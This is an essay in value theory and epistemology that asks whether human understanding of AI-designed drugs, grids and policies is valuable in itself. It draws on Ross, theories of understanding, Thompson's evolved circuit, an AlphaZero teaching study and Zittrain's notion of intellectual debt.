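# Living with AI-built solutions that no human understands, and whether understanding is valuable in itself

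## Two futures that differ only in whether people understand them

To understand something is to grasp why it is so or how it works. People who understand a thing can explain it, predict what it will do and apply what they know to new cases. This is clearly useful, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding is also good for its own sake, so that a life or a society with more of it goes better even if nothing else changes. The question belongs to value theory, the part of ethics about what is good and bad rather than which actions are right and wrong. AI makes the question practical, because AI systems can produce results that work but that no human can explain.

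Comparing two futures makes the dispute clearer. In both, AI systems design, build and run most of what people depend on, including medicines, power grids, flood defences and economic policy. A solution here means anything that reliably does a job for people. In the understood future, for each solution, some people know how it works, and a curious outsider with time and some aptitude can learn it from them. In the opaque future, nobody understands the solutions, and nobody could in practice, however long they studied. The barrier may also hold in principle, for any human mind, but the comparison does not require that.

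Everything else is the same. People live equally long and are equally rich. The AI systems are equally safe, and the comparison assumes they do not turn on anyone in either future, even if a reader doubts that this will happen. People in both futures are free to vote, change jobs, refuse treatments and move house. The solutions are also equally reliable, which is easy to forget because in ordinary life the things people can fix are usually the things somebody understands.

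In the understood future, a drug cures, say, 95 of every 100 patients with a certain tumour, and textbooks explain how. The drug binds to a faulty protein that makes the cells divide, the division stops, and the immune system clears away what is left. It fails in the other five because a second mutation changes the protein's shape. A medical student can learn all this in an afternoon and work out which patients will need something else. In the opaque future, a drug also cures 95 of every 100, with the same side effects and at the same price. An AI system identifies the other five in advance, as accurately as the student would, and supplies the alternative. But no doctor or chemist can tell a patient why the drug works. They have only the formula, the trial results and perhaps a printout of the AI's reasoning that runs to millions of steps. The two futures differ in the same way for the grid,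 the flood defences and everything else, and people do equally well in both.

### Good for something, and good in itself

*Value Theory* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes the theory of the right, which concerns whether actions are right or wrong, from the theory of value, which concerns how good or bad states of affairs are, including those nobody chose. One can therefore hold that the opaque future is worse without blaming the people who built it or advising patients to refuse the unexplained drug.

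Something has instrumental value if it is worth having because of what it leads to, as money is. It has final value, or is "valuable in itself", if it is worth having for its own sake, apart from any further result. Many philosophers call this "intrinsic value", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines in much the same way. One thing can have both kinds of value. Health, for example, lets people work and travel, but most people would want it even if they had nowhere to go. Understanding clearly has instrumental value, since someone who knows why a drug works is better placed to design the next one. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding would still be valuable without any such benefits.

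The usual test of whether something is valuable in itself comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1903 that one should judge a thing's value by considering it in isolation. Philosophers have since mostly used this isolation test to compare two situations that differ in a single feature. If one situation is better, that feature matters in itself. The procedure resembles a controlled experiment, but it relies on someone's considered judgement instead of a measurement.

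Hurka describes two views of how far a state must be isolated from its surroundings to judge its intrinsic goodness. On the strict view, a state's intrinsic goodness may depend only on properties that involve no relation to anything else. The test is to imagine a universe containing only that state and ask whether that universe would be good. On the looser view, a state's intrinsic goodness is its share of the world's overall goodness, even if that share depends on its surroundings. Hurka's example is the claim that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it, and only the looser view counts such goodness as intrinsic. He thinks the choice between the views makes no substantive difference, because a claim made in one vocabulary can be translated into the other.

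The looser view is much easier to apply to understanding. Understanding the cancer drug is a relation to it, and it is hard to imagine a universe that contains someone's understanding of why the drug works but no drug, tumour or chemistry. The paired futures avoid this difficulty because they keep the rest of the world in place, so we can ask what difference the understanding makes there.

### Ross's two universes

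The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross used this method to argue against hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Early in *The Right and the Good* (1930), he remarks that on reflection people think good character, or "an intelligent understanding of the world", at least as good as pleasure. He argues for this later, in his chapter on what things are good, by imagining two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same extent. The inhabitants of one understand the nature and laws of their universe far better. Ross thought that nobody could doubt that this universe is better. Since virtue, pleasure and the way pleasure is shared out are the same in both, only the difference in understanding can explain the preference.

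Ross believed that the only things good in themselves were virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, or at least that every other good was some combination of them. So when he compared two universes that differed in knowledge but were equal in the other three, he had, on his view, held every other good equal. A reader with a longer list of goods has more to hold equal. Hurka, for instance, counts achievement, the realising of a difficult goal, alongside knowledge. If the universe with more understanding also contains more achievement, Ross's universes differ in two goods, and either could be the reason for judging one universe better. The paired futures partly avoid this problem because AI systems do the inventing in both, so the people in neither future made their cancer drug.

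The two futures also differ less than Ross's two universes do. People in his less fortunate universe are ignorant of nature and its laws in general. People in the opaque future may know as much physics, chemistry and history as anyone alive today, or much more, and may teach evolution and general relativity to teenagers. But they don't understand the things they depend on. They don't know why a drug works, how the power grid stays up, or why an economic policy keeps unemployment low.

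Ross's verdict therefore does not automatically apply to this pair, and his own scale gives some reason to expect a smaller difference in value. He held that knowledge of general principles is worth more than knowledge of isolated facts, and that its worth increases with how much it explains. Hurka reports that many writers on knowledge likewise value knowing an abstract physical law above knowing the particular phenomena that fall under it. By that measure, the people in the opaque future may keep the best part of human knowledge and lose a large amount of engineering detail. But if the AI systems build their drugs and grids on principles deeper than any that people have reached, the people in that future lack some of the most valuable knowledge and may not even know that they lack it. The description of the two futures does not settle which is the case, and the answer may well change one's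 verdict.

### What the isolation test can and cannot show

Ross compared two worlds to argue for the value of virtue, as he did for understanding. Both worlds contain equal pleasure, but people in one act from good motives and people in the other act from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* gives the hedonist's objection that two such worlds would never be equal in pleasure, because virtuous people produce more of it. Ross answers by supposing that the virtuous world suffers far more disease, so that the totals are equal, and he still finds it the better world. The hedonist can then reply that we may prefer the virtuous world because we expect it to do better in the long run, since its people seem more likely to find a cure, treat the sick with sympathy and stay united under strain.

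Understanding is often pleasant, and living among things that nobody can explain may be irritating, so the future that people understand may be happier. Ross's device removes this difference. We can imagine that people in that future also have slightly worse hay fever, enough to cancel the extra pleasure. If their future still seems better, the extra pleasure was not the reason.

The worry about the long run is harder to remove. Someone may agree that the opaque future is exactly as safe and still think, half-consciously, about the day the machines stop, which is a sensible worry in every real case. People formed their attitudes to understanding in a world where those who understood their tools usually coped better when the tools broke, and stipulating equal safety does not undo those attitudes. One can try to remove the worry by comparing finished histories instead of futures. Suppose that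 both societies flourished for ten thousand years, that every failure was promptly repaired, and that both societies ended on the same day for the same reason. Anyone who still judges the understood history to be better is probably not thinking of risk, but if the preference has faded, it was mostly about risk.

The opposite distortion is also possible. A person who sees no difference between the futures may be picturing their own life, in which they would never have opened the textbook on the cancer drug. Their indifference shows that they would not miss the understanding, but not that a world in which nobody has it is just as good.

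Another problem arises if the two futures cannot be equal in every other respect, and freedom of choice is the doubtful case. In the opaque future, patients can learn the odds and effects of every treatment and then accept or refuse it, and voters can do the same with every economic policy. Some would say that freedom of choice requires nothing more. Others would say that people who cannot follow the reasons for a policy are not really governing themselves, even if they vote on it. If they are right, an opaque future cannot be equally free, and people who judge it worse may be judging its loss of freedom. The comparison would then no longer test the value of understanding alone, though it would still be useful for showing that understanding is part of freedom and not merely one of its causes.

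Even a clear verdict for the understood future would not show how much understanding is worth, because all else is equal and any final value, however slight, is enough to make that future better. Someone who favours it may therefore consistently refuse to give up one cured patient for it. The test also cannot settle disagreements. Ross thought the only sound way to draw up a list of goods was to reflect directly on what we really think, but a convinced hedonist can reflect on the two universes and report that they are equally good. Philosophers then have to ask whose judgement is more trustworthy, and why, and for that they need arguments about what understanding is and what it does for a life.

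### The interpreters and the oracle

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined something close to the opaque future in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*. (He later renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science"; see Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.) The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has not received a report of original research for 25 years. The superior scientists are "metahumans" rather than machines, people whose parents had them genetically altered as embryos. They exchange findings by a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use, and the journals print translations that baffle even the most brilliant human readers.

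The human scientists who have not quit have become interpreters. Some decipher the translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one team's reading of decade-old work in genetics. Others take metahuman appliances apart to learn what physical principles they run on, rather than to copy them. A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance. Its members argue over the neutrinos coming from a collider under the Gobi Desert, which they observe with a portable metahuman detector that no human can explain.

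Chiang removes the ordinary reasons for alarm. His editorialist concedes the benefits of metahuman science and describes an economy of abundance in which humans face neither competition nor extinction. Yet most readers will feel that these scientists have lost something. The loss is hard to name because the story changes several things at once. Human researchers no longer discover anything first. Parents who choose the gene therapy must either let their child grow incomprehensible to them or deprive the child of its own culture. An isolation test would have to make these things the same in both futures before the loss could be attributed to the lack of understanding.

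The interpreters also raise a problem for Ross, who seems to have changed his mind after 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on him, his considered view was that intellectual activity, rather than knowledge, has value. If so, Chiang's scientists may be missing very little, since they think as hard as any researcher. To say that they are badly off, one has to hold that it matters whether the thinking leads to knowledge. The editorialist defends human science partly on instrumental grounds. He argues that humans might notice a use that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy to raise ordinary minds gradually to the metahuman level, and that "that possibility alone justifies the continuation of human research."

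A more recent illustration does involve AI. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) opens with an oracle that answers any question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof that a computer can check, or the structure of a protein that no one has imaged. It never explains why its answers are correct, and people may be unable to work that out. Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, say that most of us would use the answers and that we should. They also think such a world would have knowledge but would have lost something that science exists to provide. No one in it could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

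Of those two losses, being stranded without the oracle is a risk that the opaque future rules out by stipulation, but being unable to explain the vaccine remains a loss even if the oracle lasts for ever. Heidari and Mohseni divide their reasons for wanting human understanding along similar lines. Their instrumental reason is that a community that understands can foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of its AI systems. Another reason is collective self-determination. They side with those who doubt that an opaque society could be equally free, and write, "Control without understanding is not self-determination". They also hold that understanding is valuable in its own right.

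Heidari and Mohseni assume throughout that AI outperforms human researchers, but not that it shares human aims, so their instrumental reason still applies. They accept that it would weigh less if people could verify that AI systems were safe in this sense, but maintain that their other two reasons would weigh the same. The paired futures go further by assuming both the safety and, if it is possible, the freedom. This leaves only one of the three reasons, the value of understanding in its own right. Heidari and Mohseni give a single sentence for it, which calls understanding a cognitive achievement and refers the reader to earlier philosophers.

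## What it takes to understand a solution, and the ways of failing to

Whether understanding is valuable in itself, and how the two futures differ, both depend on what understanding is. Suppose a patient in the understood future asks why her cancer drug works, and her oncologist answers that it blocks a faulty protein. He is right and she has good reason to trust him, so she knows that the drug works and, in a limited sense, why. But she can't explain what blocking the protein does to a tumour, or why the drug fails in some patients. A medical student who has read the textbook can explain both, and so understands something that the patient only knows.

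Hannon reports in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* that French, German, Russian and Hebrew, among others, separate knowing from understanding much as English does, though he calls this evidence only suggestive. What people do after they learn a cause is better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes an example by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. They now know the cause, but a curious person would keep asking until they saw how the moon's pull makes the sea rise and fall.

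Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another the way they can pass on a fact. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, thought not, and even a clear lesson can leave a class baffled. But if you ask a friend why she is late and she says "traffic", you understand at once. The difference seems to be what the hearer already understands. You know how traffic delays people, and an oncologist's colleague, who knows how the faulty protein drives cells to divide, would need only the one sentence that left the patient puzzled. So even if AI systems attached a true sentence of this kind to every drug, the opaque future would stay opaque as long as nobody had the background to use it.

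### What the main accounts require

Many philosophers of science treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, usually knowledge of causes. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) defends this view, and Stephen Grimm later added an account of what the person must be able to do with the knowledge. *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm 2015) gives the example of a woman in a café who nudges her table with her knee and spills her coffee. Understanding the spill means seeing that it depended on the nudge and not on the music, the time of day or the colour of the cup. One could draw this as a map, with arrows between the things that depend on each other. Grimm argues that it is not enough to accept such a map because an expert drew it. A person who understands can work out which parts of the map would change, and which would not, if another part changed.

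For the cancer drug, the map runs from the drug to the protein, then to cell division, and then to the size of the tumour. The student can work out that a second mutation will break the first link by changing the protein's shape. The patient has accepted one link on authority and cannot work out anything further from it. Kareem Khalifa, who also thinks of understanding as knowledge of explanations, would credit her with a little understanding, because on his account it comes in degrees. He denies that it requires any special mental power, since scientists already use the relevant abilities when they test explanations and reject the bad ones.

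Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that someone understands a subject if their beliefs about it are true and they see the explanatory connections among them, and that how they came by the beliefs matters much less. He imagines a reader who learns why the Comanches dominated the southern plains from the one accurate book on a shelf of bad ones. Many philosophers would say that this reader was too lucky to have knowledge, but Kvanvig says that she still understands. Grimm replies with the case of a man whose drugged coffee makes him hallucinate his dog knocking over a vase just as the dog really does so. The man's beliefs are true and fit together, yet he does not seem to understand why the vase fell. Kvanvig later allowed that he might have to require a reliable source. If a chemist in the opaque future made up an explanation of how a drug works, and it fitted her evidence and happened to be true, she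 would understand the drug on Kvanvig's original view but not on Grimm's.

Linda Zagzebski also thinks that understanding consists in seeing connections, and she infers that people can always tell whether they have it. This seems wrong for drugs, power grids and anything else in the physical world. Grimm describes someone who finds the refrigerator warm, sees that it is unplugged and assumes that is the cause. In fact a short circuit had stopped the refrigerator, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people regularly overestimate how well they understand familiar machines such as bicycles and helicopters. A society could therefore believe that it lived in the understood future and be mistaken, because its textbooks gave satisfying but false explanations of why its drugs worked.

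Catherine Elgin holds that some partly false accounts can still give understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives two of her cases. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, even though humans and the other great apes actually descended from a common ancestor. Copernicus wrongly thought that the earth goes round the sun in a circle, yet he understood the motions of the planets better than the astronomers before him. Pritchard has answered that scientists who use a simplified law, such as the ideal gas law, know that it is a simplification and so need not believe anything false. This answer covers the gas law, but not the child or Copernicus, who believed their false claims.

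If Elgin is right, people in the opaque future may understand more than they seem to. AI systems could give them a simple account of each drug, wrong in detail but good enough for doctors to predict most of what the drug does. People who learned these accounts would have some understanding by her standard. Those who think understanding requires truth would say that they had a useful fiction.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. He separates it from the feeling of understanding, since people can have either one without the other. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning roughly one they can use. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see what the theory implies for a situation before they do the exact calculation. The medical student, for example, can see without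 computing any forces between molecules that a drug will not fit a protein of a different shape. A chemist who checked every line of an AI system's million-step derivation, but could not guess what would happen if the molecule were slightly longer, would not understand the drug on this account. Intelligibility also depends on the user's training, so a theory that one generation of chemists cannot use may become usable for the next.

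Alison Hills lists abilities that can serve as a working test of understanding, whichever account is correct. She thinks that someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, supply the reason for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. A student who understands why the cancer drug works can follow the textbook, explain the drug to a patient, and infer from its effect on the protein that tumours will shrink. She can say why a patient recovered, predict what a related drug for a related protein will do, and suggest the second mutation as a possible reason a particular patient did not recover.

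The patient who trusted her oncologist might follow the textbook with help, but she would fail the rest for now. Doctors in the opaque future fail all of it, because they have only the trial results.

A person can have some of the abilities Hills describes without the others. A mechanic may be able to diagnose engines he has never seen but be hopeless at explaining them, and a lecturer may explain a topic fluently but be lost as soon as a student changes the example. It therefore seems better to use the test to measure how much someone understands than to set a pass mark.

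Hills holds that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. In her example, a pupil works out from an accurate history book why Napoleon was a great general, and ignores a trusted teacher who denies it only out of dislike. Hills says that the pupil understands why Napoleon was great but does not know why, because the teacher's word is evidence that the pupil should have heeded. Hannon does not share the intuition, and Hills admits that "you understand why but you don't know why" sounds wrong. The comparison of the two futures does not depend on who is right, because the doctors in the opaque future have neither the knowledge of causes that Grimm requires nor the abilities that Hills requires.

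### What there is to understand

A person might understand several things about a solution, but people who ask whether anyone understands a drug or a power grid often have only one in mind. The first is the mechanism, or how the parts produce the result, such as a cancer drug binding to a protein. The second is the overall strategy, which for that drug is to stop the tumour's cells dividing and let the immune system clear them away. The third is the goal the solution serves, and the fourth is the grounds for trusting it, such as the trials and what they can and cannot establish.

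A statistician who ran the drug's trial may understand the grounds for trusting it better than anyone, yet know no chemistry. A chemist may know how the molecule binds but not whether it is safe in people. Many newspaper readers understand the strategy behind the drug but none of the details. Knowing the mechanism without the goal is stranger, but AI systems could make it common. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a sluice gate works but not why the flood-control system has opened it on a dry day.

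Some philosophers think that good grounds for trusting a solution are enough for most purposes. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that researchers may justifiably believe the output of an algorithm that reliably gives trustworthy results, whether or not they know how it works. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) apply a similar view to astronomy, where researchers want to use machine learning to turn radio signals into pictures of black holes more quickly. They would trust such a method only where other methods can check it independently, but with that check in place they see little need to explain how it works. A computer-checked proof that no mathematician can explain is an extreme case, because it offers nearly perfect grounds for trust but no insight.

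The doctors of the opaque future can understand their drug's trials as well as anyone, and they know its goal is to cure the patient. But they don't know its mechanism and, in the starkest version, don't know its strategy either. In a milder version, people would know the strategy of everything they depend on, but not the detailed mechanism of any of it. Many readers who dislike the opaque future might find this version tolerable. If so, what they mind losing in the opaque future is the general idea of how things work.

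Understanding a solution is also different from understanding the system that produced it. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes what a person understands, such as the layout of Manhattan, from the representation through which they understand it, such as a map. An AI system's record of how it found a drug would be a poor representation of how the drug works. If the drug is simple, chemists could work out how it works without looking inside the system, even if the system is impenetrable. Someone may also understand how a search for solutions proceeds and have no idea why the winning solution works.

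### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into the debate about computer simulations. In 2004 he called the relation between the start and end of a simulation opaque when, in words that Doboszewski and Elder quote, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". A computer may take billions of steps to produce a weather forecast, too many for anyone to go through. In 2009 Humphreys gave a more general definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know everything about it that bears on whether its result can be trusted. It is essentially opaque to them if, given the kind of creature they are, they could not know all of it.

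Humphreys's definition usefully specifies for whom and when a process is opaque, but opacity in his sense is not the same as a lack of understanding. A computer that adds up a billion receipts takes more steps than anyone could inspect, so it is opaque by his standard, yet anybody who can add understands why the total is right. Someone can also inspect every step of a short process and still not understand it. Eric Winsberg's description of climate models comes closer to what is missing in the opaque future. He calls the models opaque, to some degree, because the people who build them do not always know which features make them succeed or fail.

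A solution may be opaque because nobody has studied it yet, in which case ordinary research can fix that. It may be too long or complicated to follow in practice, as Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz say of the computations in deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind most current AI. Better summaries, more time or better training might then help. Or humans may be unable to understand it even in principle, which Humphreys calls essential opacity, and then only a change in human minds would help.

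The sociologist Jenna Burrell counts secrecy among the sources of opacity, along with scale and the audience's lack of technical training. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Outsiders cannot examine it because it belongs to a company, although its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. Such secrecy can be unfair to defendants, but a program that its makers understand is not opaque to humanity. If AI systems had a simple explanation and withheld it, no human would understand the solution, but the systems could quickly change that by sharing the explanation.

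These cases look alike from outside, because in each one nobody the public can ask can explain the solution. Finding out which kind of case it is can take years of work.

### The circuit that nobody designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, presented an electronic circuit that no engineer had designed. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and zero for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, and limited the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner of cells with no clock. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat, so many people thought the task was impossible.

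A string of 1,800 bits determined the chip's wiring. A computer started with fifty random strings, loaded each into the real chip, and scored it by how much the average output differed between the tones. It then recombined the better strings and added random changes to make the next fifty, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. The final circuit's output switched cleanly between the two voltages and looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

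Thompson understood the goal and the search procedure completely, but not the circuit that the search had produced. To find out which cells mattered, he held them at constant values and watched for a change in the output. Only 32 of the 100 cells affected it. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he froze them. He suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The frequencies at which the circuit switched also moved up or down when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the same wiring into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though 100 more generations of the search restored perfect performance.

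Engineers later went back to the circuit with a much larger set of tools. They found that it measures the length of each high pulse in the input signal and determines its output within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends. But every test they could devise showed the circuit to be inactive during the pulse. Its power consumption drops to the resting level, and a detector they built to catch very brief signals found none. Somehow the circuit still ends up in a different state after a long pulse than after a short one.

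They could explain what happens next. One part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn this into a steady output. They also explained how the unconnected cells affect the circuit, which is by lying beside the path of these signals and changing their timing slightly. But the researchers could not find the effect that first records the pulse's length. Their best guess was a slow build-up or loss of electric charge somewhere in the chip. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced the behaviour.

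The remaining gap comes from the difficulty of physical access, which does not fit the usual kinds of opacity well. Nobody was keeping a secret, plenty of people had looked, 32 cells are not too many to think about, and there is no reason to suppose that a slow leak of charge is beyond human minds. But attaching a probe to the circuit sometimes altered or destroyed its behaviour, and the models engineers could take apart lacked the property they were looking for. An AI-designed drug that depends on some delicate feature of living cells could be opaque in the same way. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) describes an open-source platform for repeating experiments like Thompson's on newer chips, so the barrier is at most temporary.

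Even this partial explanation was useful. Every high half of the incoming wave resets the logic to the same fixed state, so the circuit is very unlikely to develop a fault that builds up slowly over months. The engineers therefore had better grounds for trusting the circuit than the original tests gave them, although they still did not know how it kept time.

Thompson also explains why human designs are usually easier to understand. Engineers cannot calculate everything that happens in a piece of silicon, so they divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and build larger parts out of those. The search scored only results, so its designs did not have to follow these limits. An AI system that designs by testing real objects could produce equally strange solutions for the same reason. One that has to present its designs to people might be made to respect the limits,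 though its designs would perhaps perform less well.

### Could anything stay opaque for ever?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If so, no solution has to remain opaque to us. He argued for this in a 2011 book, partly from the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper or a machine to help. A superior mind might therefore be faster and hold more at once, but people can use machines to make up for both. Deutsch thinks that claiming something would still be incomprehensible to us amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

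Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk who worked through an AI system's reasoning by hand would reach the right formula and still fail every part of Hills's test. Deutsch would agree that following rules is not enough, since he thinks people understand things by creating explanations. But then he needs to add to the theory of computation the claim that a mind able to create some explanations can create any of them. The evidence for that claim is the impressive record of what people have come to understand, which could not include anything they were unable to understand.

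In *Apocalyptic Technology*, the philosopher Chirimuuta doubts that everything can be figured out. She began as a vision scientist, and in the early 2000s she worked on simple mathematical models of cells in the visual cortex. The models made sense but predicted the cells' responses well only in a narrow range of cases. About fifteen years later, other labs were using deep neural networks to predict responses to realistic images far more accurately, but the networks gave them no idea what the cells were doing. Her former supervisor told her that the new methods worked but meant giving up on science.

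She traces scientists' confidence to Galileo and Newton, who expected nature to be simple and intelligible because they believed that God had made both nature and the human mind. Scientists kept the expectation after they dropped the theology. She argues that our minds evolved for survival, which gives us no reason to expect the world to make sense to us.

This removes a reason for confidence in Deutsch's claim but doesn't disprove it. Scientists may one day find a good theory of those cells, and a few decades of failure is not long. Still, her example suggests that a thing may work through so many small influences, with so little pattern among them, that no explanation of it is much shorter than a full description. Deutsch's argument doesn't address this possibility. He could say that such a thing can be explained and that people could understand it with enough help, but it is hard to see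 what they would have understood.

Even if he is right about everything else, time is a problem. Someone who read one step of an AI system's reasoning every second, for eight hours every day, would need nearly a year to read ten million steps and about 95 years to read a billion. Machines can summarise, and a good summary may be enough for understanding, but someone still has to find one and a person has to learn it. New solutions may also arrive faster than people can study the old ones. Astronomers already have a small version of this problem with data. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the collaboration that images black holes published an image in 2024 from observations made in 2018, and it expects to collect far more data in future.

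So even if people could understand each solution with enough time and help, they might never understand most of them, and that would be enough to bring about the opaque future. If Deutsch is right, though, they would miss out because they lacked time, memory and good teaching, some of which AI systems might supply, and not because of a fixed limit of the human mind.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

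A chess experiment offers some evidence about whether AI systems could teach people what the systems have learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether top players could learn ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not.

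They looked for the ideas inside the program's neural network, which turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They wanted a second list, *v*, that distinguished the preferred line from the rejected ones. In the basic case, it had to satisfy *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every move considered, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. (The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results.) Many lists satisfy this, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs, to keep out irrelevant detail. Each resulting *v* represented one candidate concept.

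To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the relevant positions. After training on examples of a concept, the earlier version had to do better on unseen positions, and the researchers compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test for novelty, the researchers checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced each concept more accurately than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

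Finally, the researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and were then tested again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood such plans and did not merely copy them.

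The players learned strategy. They did not need to learn how the network computes anything, because their subject was chess. They learned mostly from examples, without a new vocabulary. They could apply an idea to similar cases, which is a demanding part of Hills's test, but the scores measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, not how well the players could explain the idea. Four players are too few for much of a comparison between ways of teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles.

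Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because players that strong might just be able to grasp the new ideas with help, and might generalise from examples that would mean nothing to a club player. In the understood future, explanations are open to curious outsiders, so teaching each idea to only four people in the world would be a much smaller achievement.

The experiment supports Deutsch to the extent that people could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas that were new to them. It provides little evidence about the rest, because the method can find only concepts that fit its simple mathematical form, and it kept only those that a weaker program could learn. The rejected candidates included ideas that people already had and ideas that applied to a single position, so the 97.6 per cent does not measure how much of AlphaZero's chess people cannot understand.

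## Reasons to want comprehension that come from risk and from self-government

If people can learn only some of what AI systems know, they will have to use the rest without understanding it. Most people's first objection is that this is dangerous. The opaque future is assumed to be safe, but real AI systems are not guaranteed to be, so it matters what the danger is and what would have to be true for it to disappear. If people would still want to understand what they use once the danger was gone, they must have another reason.

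### How a lack of comprehension does harm

People notice errors more easily when they know what should have happened. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a neural network that was more accurate than other methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, yet ranked patients with asthma as safer than patients in general. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the ranking looked wrong, but someone who knew nothing about asthma would have had no reason to question it. Asthma patients ranked as safer because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saves many of them. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide whom to send home, some of these patients would probably have died.

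Repair also depends on comprehension. In the summer of 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine update to its payment software. Millions of customers could not withdraw money, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not pay his bail. The bank took days to find out what had gone wrong, even though people had written the software. In the opaque future, if an AI system that ran a bank failed, staff could return to an older version or ask another AI system for help, but no person could find the fault.

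People who have a theory of why something works can also predict when it will stop working. The medical student can work out that a second mutation will make the cancer drug ineffective before she meets a patient with that mutation. Without a theory, people learn the limits only through failures. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, and Google's image-recognition system then classified it, with complete confidence, as guacamole. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle. Google's engineers knew how they had built the system but not how it recognised a cat, so they could not have predicted which pictures of cats it would misclassify.

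Skills can die out while everything works. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Jeannot, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, describes how this might happen in science. If an AI system does in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, a university has good reason to hire fewer students. Output rises at first, but later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few people know enough to evaluate or correct the AI systems. Jeannot presents this as a risk and does not measure it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well, were worse at finding faults in code, and had not saved much time. The experiment studied learners over a short period, so it is weak evidence about whole professions over generations.

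Finally, people may fail to notice that a system has the wrong aims. Suppose an AI system sets a country's taxes and spending, and does what the voters asked, except that it gives no weight to anyone who will be alive in fifty years. Its results look excellent for decades. An economist who understood the policy could see in the first year that it pushed costs onto later generations. If no one understood it, people would find out only when the costs arrived.

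### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls the practice of using answers now and leaving the explanations for later "intellectual debt". Most criticism of AI concerns its failures, but Zittrain thinks people should also worry about what happens when it "gets it right", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019). His term adapts "technical debt", the engineers' name for the extra work that builds up after hasty fixes, like those that made the Scottish bank's software so hard to untangle. He does not object to every use of unexplained answers. Doctors used aspirin for almost a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and nobody needs a theory of why a computer's recipe for peanut butter and banana pizza tastes good. But he expects machine learning to spread the practice from drug discovery to nearly every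 field.

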